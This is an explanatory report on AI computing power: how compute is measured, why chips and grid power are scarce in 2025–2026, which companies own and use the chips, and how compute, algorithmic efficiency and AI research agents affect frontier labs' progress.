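# Control of AI computing power: who holds it, how it is allocated, and what that means for governance

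## What AI compute is and why it is scarce

Compute is the AI industry's term for the computing power used to develop and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first developed for video games). Google and Amazon have their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Thousands of chips are housed together in data centres, which provide electricity, cooling and fast connections between them. Chips and data centres are expensive, a few companies hold most of them, and demand has exceeded supply since late 2025. Whoever allocates compute therefore has some influence over which companies can compete and which research gets done.

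AI companies use compute in two broad ways, training and inference. In training, chips work through large amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers to produce or improve it. Inference runs a finished model, whether for a customer asking a chatbot a question or for the company's own engineers. R&D compute includes training and also experiments, most of which never lead to a product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference. The group had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Many chips can do both training and inference, so each company has to decide how to divide them.

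### One fleet in three units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOPs measures work done, such as the total computation that went into one model, and lawmakers set compute thresholds in FLOPs.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a format that trades precision for speed. Epoch AI rates other chips against that figure, so a GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as 2.53 H100e.

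Gigawatts measure the electricity a fleet can draw at any one moment. Data-centre owners tend to announce their plans in gigawatts. OpenAI has disclosed that its fleet grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. No other frontier lab (a company or division that builds the most capable models) has published yearly figures like these.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert those gigawatts into chips, and a simplified version follows. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment around it, draws about 1,453 watts, so if OpenAI had used all 1.9 GW for H100s, it would have had about 1.31 million of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts, so an all-GB200 fleet would have held about 909,000 chips, equivalent to 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the real fleet had about 1.48 chips of the older Hopper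 generation (the H100 and H200) for every Blackwell chip. That combination draws about 4,240 watts and supplies 4.01 H100e, which comes to about 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million for the fleet. Epoch AI's full model also includes some even older chips and accounts for uncertainty in OpenAI's figure. Its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Multiplying by the H100's rated speed gives the fleet's maximum capacity, about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 3 × 10²⁶ a day. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed.

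The weakest step in this estimate is interpreting "gigawatt", which can mean the power that reaches the computing equipment (IT power) or the power of the whole site, including cooling, which is 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI thinks it about 90% likely that OpenAI meant IT power. Some published totals count only the power used by the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives more than 10 GW for all the chips the group tracks, before any overhead for servers or buildings. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from the company's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and the market price of chip time, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The two methods share few inputs, so the figure of about 1.7 million looks fairly reliable for an estimate of this kind.

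The ratio between power and H100e also changes over time, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's electrical power grew between nine and ten times in two years, while its H100e grew about 17 times. H100e is also a theoretical rating that leaves out memory and networking, so 50,000 chips get the same score whether they are tightly networked or scattered across small sites, though only the tightly networked chips are much use for a large training run.

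### Four kinds of control

Controlling compute can mean making the chips, owning them, holding a contract to use them, or deciding which project runs on them. Different people often hold these powers over the same chip.

A chip maker such as Nvidia designs the processor, usually pays a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC to make it, and chooses which customers to supply. An owner buys the chips and houses them. The largest owners are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle). Newer companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, buy chips mainly to rent them out. A contract holder pays to use someone else's chips for a period. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent AI developers, are mostly contract holders, and Epoch AI notes that they own very little of the hardware they use. Within the company using the chips, a person or committee decides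 what runs on them at any given time.

| Fleet | Maker | Owner | Right to use | Decides what runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main fleet | Mostly Nvidia | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | OpenAI, by contract | OpenAI's management |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic, by contract | Anthropic's management |
| TPUs assigned to Google DeepMind | Google | Google | Google DeepMind, by internal allocation | Google's management |

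Ranking companies by the AI compute they own can give very different results from ranking them by the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that the Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power. Amazon owns all of these chips, but Anthropic uses nearly all of them.

A company can also profit from compute that it cannot redirect. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their cloud customers and run them in their own data centres. The developer may earn money from those chips but lack "operational control" over them, as Epoch AI points out, so it cannot switch them to research at will. The compute Microsoft used this way may have been as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

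Even in a company with plenty of chips, a team can lose compute because someone higher up favours another project. Google makes TPUs and owns vast numbers of chips. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal recounted, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI.

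### Why supply cannot quickly follow demand

The same article gives the plainest measure of the shortage, a 60% rise in a year in the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research and consulting firm that specialises in chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains how the firm builds its price index. Each month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and buyers, takes the middle half of the prices they report, and checks these against actual deals. It chose one-year contracts because list prices on cloud websites change late and few large buyers pay them. The index rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

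The 60% rise is measured from or near that low. If rents started at $1.70, the new price is about $2.70, still below the roughly $3 that Epoch AI gives for 2023. SemiAnalysis also brokers some rentals, so it has a stake in a busy market. But separate figures from Ornn Data, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, also show H100 rents up 35% since January 2026 and rents for the H200, a similar chip with more memory, up 160%. These increases are striking because the chips are years old, better ones are on sale, and before late 2025 most of the industry expected their rents to keep falling.

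In most markets a price rise like that would bring in new supply within months, and companies are investing heavily. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was set to grow another 75% in 2026. Yet in *Key questions on energy and AI* (June 2026), the IEA kept its central forecast for data-centre electricity demand in 2030 close to the one it had made a year earlier, because of bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and technology. The small change in the forecast despite the jump in spending is good evidence that something other than money is in short supply.

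The first obstacles come before a chip leaves the factory. After a manufacturer has made the processor, a step called advanced packaging joins it to stacks of very fast memory so that data can move quickly between them. Without the packaging or the memory, the processor is useless for AI. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA named advanced packaging, memory and power equipment as the main supply-chain bottlenecks and expected them to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). SemiAnalysis also reports a shortage of capacity on one of TSMC's most advanced production lines.

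A shortage of one part can also hold back everything downstream. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading in early 2026 for four to five times their level a year earlier. To protect their margins, server manufacturers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some data-centre operators then found that new clusters would earn too little, and delayed or dropped them. As a result, fewer chips reached the rental market, and rental prices rose further.

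The servers also need electricity, and a company can finish a data centre before the grid is ready to power it. Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian magazine article on the IEA's outlook, says a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. Large transformers used to arrive in 6 to 12 months and now take 24 to 48. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, on the same outlook, puts the lag for transmission lines at three to five times the data centre's construction time. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned more data-centre capacity than the local grids can support even at their peak, and the IEA expects that some of it will never be built. Some developers are turning to on-site gas turbines, but these are also scarce,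 and the agency's satellite tracking found many of these projects still at an early stage.

The world has about 120 GW of data centres of all kinds, and the International Energy Agency expects another 120 GW by 2030, three quarters of it for AI. Data centres' electricity use would double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. For comparison, OpenAI's 1.9 GW, running at full capacity all year, would use about 17 terawatt-hours. The agency also tracks 93 sites built specially for AI, whose capacity it put at 17 GW in September 2026, up from under 2 GW two years before. Plans for those sites total about 50 GW, so roughly two thirds of that capacity was not yet in place. Announcements are a poor guide to what will be built. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained to the Wall Street Journal that developers cancel some projects and build others much smaller than promised.

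Local opposition slows construction further. Residents near proposed sites often blame data centres for higher electricity bills, and the Wall Street Journal lists regulation and political backlash among the things holding up building. However, the IEA has found no clear relationship so far between growth in data-centre capacity and electricity prices. A data centre that uses spare grid capacity and pays its share can lower other customers' bills, while one that forces a grid upgrade can raise them if the operator spreads the cost over everyone. Moratoriums delay projects, and the compute they would supply, whether or not residents are right about bills.

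### What would end the scarcity

For the shortage to ease, supply would have to grow faster than demand for a while, but in mid-2026 demand was growing faster. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity to process tokens was growing threefold to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold (summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Epoch AI calls the estimate informal and warns that the two rates are hard to compare directly, but even if demand were growing only fivefold a year, it would still outpace capacity.

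Better technology alone seems unlikely to close the gap. The electricity needed for each AI task is falling at a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in the history of energy, but total consumption keeps rising because more people use AI and they give it heavier work, such as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. A fall in demand would close the gap, so SemiAnalysis tracks the revenue growth of AI companies, along with the memory and wafer shortages and how quickly new clusters come into service. It doubts that price alone will sharply reduce demand soon, since it believes, partly from its own experience as a heavy user, that AI tools return many times what they cost.

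The first real sign that the shortage was easing came in November 2026, when contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips, both from the Blackwell generation, fell 10% in a month. For many contracts it was the first monthly fall that SemiAnalysis had seen, IBTimes UK reported in *'Actually Online Right Now'*. The firm attributed the fall to new supply, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Nvidia's partners were adding more than 600 MW, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was building 3 GW and planned to rent some of it out. New American export rules had also left about 300 MW, previously rented to customers abroad, without customers. The partners' capacity and the capacity affected by the export rules total about 0.9 GW, or half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

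Musk replied that prices were falling only for blocks of less than about 5,000 chips, where network speed matters little, and that rents for large, well-connected blocks were still rising significantly. He rents out chips, so he gains if people believe this. He was also trying to rent GB300s for inference, so that SpaceX could keep more of its own data centre for training, and he wanted only machines that were already running. SemiAnalysis's account partly conflicts with his, since it describes buyers bargaining over blocks of 20,000 GB300s, though for delivery in February 2027. Both could be right if the remaining shortage is of large clusters available now. Such clusters need a great deal of power in one place, and grid connections are the slowest part of the supply chain to expand, so the shortage will probably end last for their buyers.

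## What extra compute gives an AI company

While compute is scarce, a company with more of it than its rivals can use the surplus to train larger models, run more experiments to find better methods, or run more inference, either for customers or for AI agents that help with its own research. At OpenAI, experiments and inference now appear to use much more compute than the final training of released models, although larger models were once the obvious reason to want more chips.

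### Larger training runs

The case for larger models comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's quality from the resources its developer puts into training it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

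L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B set how much loss comes from having too small a model and too little data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

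Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. The formula puts its loss at 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. With three times the compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more data, the predicted loss falls to 1.90. With ten times the compute, it falls to 1.86. More compute reliably lowers the loss, but each tenfold increase removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, so these figures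 show the general shape of the curve rather than exact losses.

Small falls in loss can still bring large changes in ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the losses of the company's models on a private collection of code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. Pachocki stressed that it had not been clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

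The 2022 formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever scored well. This can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares losses with scores on a capability index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the figures by IT之家. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

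Reinforcement learning also used little compute at first. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* (2025) put the reasoning training of one version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. But compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. No company can expand its fleet of chips as fast as reasoning training was growing, so at that rate reinforcement learning would come to take up a large share of training compute.

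Pretraining has since picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki credits the change mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. The data come from one company's own code. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this.

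None of this requires enormous final training runs. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, counting reinforcement learning. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions. Running at a third of its rated speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ FLOPs in about a day, if a single job could use every chip. After such a training run, a company on that scale has nearly all of its year's compute left for other things.

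### More experiments

Much of the rest goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that research took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The estimate covers only one company in one year, but it fits the way labs work. A researcher who thinks of a better training method tries it on a small model, then on a larger one if it helps. According to *Turning compute into intelligence*, Air Street Press' account of research at Anthropic, the results of successful experiments go to the people planning the big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute.

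Experiments produce algorithmic efficiency, meaning more capability from a given amount of compute. If a new method doubles efficiency, a company can train an equally capable model with half the chips, or do with its existing chips what previously took twice as many.

Better data can improve training efficiency as much as better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical published training recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

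Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so they may have missed some of the progress. Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs and fourfold at 10²⁵. A company with little compute might test such a method, see almost no benefit and drop it. A company with more compute could run a test large enough to show the benefit.

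### More inference

A company can also turn compute into revenue by running models for customers, and then spend the revenue on more compute. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd's figures for the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, show combined revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic started from a smaller base, but its growth suggests that a company with a good product can earn revenue first and then use it to buy compute.

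An AI company's own agents compete with its customers for chips. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. The company estimated that from August 2026 Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and took some part in more than 90%. Such agents are close to extra staff, so a lab that once had to recruit for months to grow its research team can now add to it by moving chips away from customers, although it gives up what those customers would have paid.

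### Does the company with the most compute lead?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the clearest case that compute will decide which AI lab wins. At a conference in June 2026, he suggested that the lab with the most compute will win if the leading labs' models keep improving quickly and roughly in step, Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reported. He estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, against about a billion using ChatGPT, and expected demand to exceed supply permanently. When two companies have equally good models and neither can serve everyone, the one with more chips sells more. It is much less certain that the models will stay equally good. Brockman also had an incentive to believe this, since OpenAI had raised $122 billion that year and planned to put much of it into data centres.

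Google DeepMind gave a similar explanation for its own success. In October 2026 its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's usual trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt. The organisational investment may have mattered more than it sounds. Google already had a huge fleet of chips in August 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. Gemini 4 soon made that verdict look premature, but if SemiAnalysis was right about the cause, Google had fallen behind for a time despite having plenty of chips.

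Anthropic's leaders have argued that methods matter more than compute. Daniela Amodei, its president, said in January 2026 that the company had led with a fraction of its rivals' compute. That fraction was not tiny, since at the end of 2025 the Project Rainier campus alone gave Anthropic more than a quarter of OpenAI's estimated computing power, and Anthropic had other sites as well. Still, its lead suggests that having the most compute does not by itself determine which company is ahead.

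Kaplan went further in December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The low training totals support this, and earlier totals were low too. According to the blogger Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model, but that later models would be much bigger. Yet most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 also used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and they were far more capable. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips.

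The best outside evidence comes from METR, an AI evaluation non-profit that studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research and development, but called that share very uncertain.

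The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarised this as "More compute is not the driver", which goes further than METR did. In examining why progress had sped up, METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Training compute could have kept growing at its old pace and still produced much of the ordinary progress. The finding also doesn't cover compute for experiments and AI agents. METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

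The companies' explanations also tend to suit their positions. OpenAI and Google, which have enormous amounts of compute, give it much of the credit, while Anthropic credits its methods. Kaplan's account is somewhat more persuasive because it came with training figures that labs normally keep secret from competitors.

### What a lead in methods is worth

Multiplying a company's compute by its algorithmic efficiency gives its effective compute, which puts the two advantages on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability, compares it with the compute used to train each model, and treats the improvement that extra compute does not explain as a gain in efficiency. It estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

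Suppose company A has a third of company B's compute. To match B, A needs methods three times as efficient. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, t years of progress multiply it by 6ᵗ, so A's methods must be t years ahead of B's, where 6ᵗ = 3. Then t = ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 0.61 years, or about seven months. A company with a tenth of B's compute would need to be about 15 months ahead.

These results depend heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If it rose only threefold a year, A would need a one-year lead. Patel and Han's small experiments imply a rate of just under twofold, at which A would need about 21 months. Those experiments left out reinforcement learning and unpublished methods, so the true rate at the frontier is probably higher. The calculation also assumes that A's methods work equally well at any scale. Some methods help only in very large training runs, and A would gain less from those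 than the calculated amount.

Most importantly, the example assumes that B does not copy A. Labs learn from published work, from staff who change employers and from the outputs of rival models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following therefore shortens their lag by about seven months, as much as the whole lead that A needs. If B could follow A as effectively, A would lose its advantage and B would still have three times the compute. Brockman described this situation, in which the models are equally good and compute decides the winner. A lab with fewer chips therefore has a strong reason to keep its methods secret.

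### Do experiments limit AI-driven research?

If AI agents do more and more of the research, a company might improve its methods very quickly without buying more chips. The main objection is that the company would still need compute to test the agents' ideas, however many they propose. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that predates METR's report, estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour that research needs, research also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms are only part of overall progress.

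Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, enough extra labour can make up for fixed compute. If it is below one, fixed compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers or agents the company adds. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would mean labour can easily replace compute. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean labour can hardly replace compute at all.

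The data cover only four companies, too few to show which model is right. The answer depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in a large AI model. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that they often can, and that capable AI researchers would choose their experiments better and learn more from each. More efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. Methods that work only at large scale count against this view, because a lab whose compute had stopped growing would lose some of its usual progress. In the 2026 essay, Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their efficiency gains every few months, and their training runs do not grow enough in that time to distort the figures much.

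METR's report gave some support to the optimists. It found no evidence that compute for experiments, or any other input, would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. Doubling both labour and compute would also double the pace, and labour would then account for 55% of the gain.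 Taking 55% of the 80% that METR attributed to AI gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

This formula has an elasticity of exactly one, between Whitfill and Wu's two results. Extra labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives only 3.5 times the progress. Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this particular equation. However, the conclusion assumes that Anthropic expanded its R&D compute as the incentive suggests. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drove the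 speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help others go faster.

Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, both the AI and the compute were necessary, and no percentage split can fully separate their contributions. The practical question is whether progress would slow if compute stopped growing. On Tadepalli's account it would slow noticeably, which is a reason to favour rules that restrict R&D compute. If Whitfill and Wu's basic model is closer to the truth, a lab could keep speeding up its progress by adding AI agents instead. But the agents run on chips too, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could add agents only by making each one use less compute or by taking compute from its experiments, training runs or customers.

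## Who owns the world's AI compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Frontier labs mostly rent chips or use some of a parent company's chips, so their use has to be estimated separately and from less evidence.

### The owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first, with about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Google led because of its own TPUs, which supplied about 3.7 million of the 5 million. Google had less Nvidia compute than Meta, which owned about 2.3 million H100e in total. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 0.85 million, including chips not yet installed. Mainland Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips.

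Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI starts with sales. It uses Nvidia's revenue and the average price of each chip model to estimate how many chips the company sold. Nvidia also tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers (usually about half), but not how much each one bought. For each customer's share, Epoch AI uses estimates from analysts at firms such as Bloomberg and Omdia. For 2024, these average 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

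Epoch AI then compared those shares with the companies' capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's sales in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending, which is implausible during an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It put Amazon and Google at about 9% each and Oracle at 7% to 8%.

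Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of revenue also understates their share of chips. If hyperscalers account for a fraction h of purchases and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average dollar. With h = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5% to 10%, so Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%.

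These steps put the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute at around 60%. Their share of all AI compute is higher because Epoch AI also credits Google with every TPU and Amazon with every Trainium chip made through 2025.

More direct evidence exists for a few owners. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and it published its capacity for each quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's reconstruction of that fleet implies 2025 revenue of about $4.9 billion, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

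### Where the ownership figures could be wrong

The estimates of how compute is split among the hyperscalers are the least reliable. Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so there is least evidence about buyers for the period when most of the compute was sold. The hyperscalers' combined share is more reliable than their individual shares because Nvidia's own statements limit how far off it can be. Epoch AI also warns that it sees only analysts' public research and that its figures are no substitute for the research that firms sell.

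Smuggling affects China's share much more than the hyperscalers'. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so counting them as Chinese would mostly shrink the "other owners" category and leave the hyperscalers' 71% unchanged. Including the chips that Meta and Microsoft make themselves, which Epoch AI leaves out, would raise the hyperscalers' share slightly.

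The choice of unit also matters because H100e leaves out memory and networking, which AI agents depend on heavily. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses a new Epoch AI index that accounts for both. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only 50% of its peak compute, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the findings. An owner with mostly Blackwell chips can therefore serve more agents than its H100e total suggests. However, in one test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell system reached only about half the speed the index predicted.

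Counting the chips in data centers would be a good check on these figures. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites individually, but they hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

### The users

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together. Each estimate is a range that Epoch thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

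| Lab | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's disclosures of its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's fleet and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's fleet and a rough estimate of the lab's share |
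| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company filings and data on two sites in Memphis |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought. Epoch AI's documentation gives it a slightly higher median, 635,000, which does not change the order.

OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank. DeepMind's interval is wide because Google does not say how much of its compute the lab gets. Epoch AI starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and assumes that about 69% of it was running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Some of that half serves DeepMind, because business customers use its Gemini models through the cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which it shares with advertising, search and other uses. DeepMind's overall share is then 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 ×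 0.57 = 0.46, and 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.57 million, close to the published median.

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone uses roughly 40% of Google's computing capacity. Adding the compute used to serve Gemini to customers would put DeepMind's total above OpenAI's. But if half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, this estimate would leave almost nothing for Google's other internal AI systems, so Epoch AI gives it limited weight.

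Meta has a similar problem. Its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are large AI models that earn a lot of money. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's working chips went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, but calls this "pretty rough".

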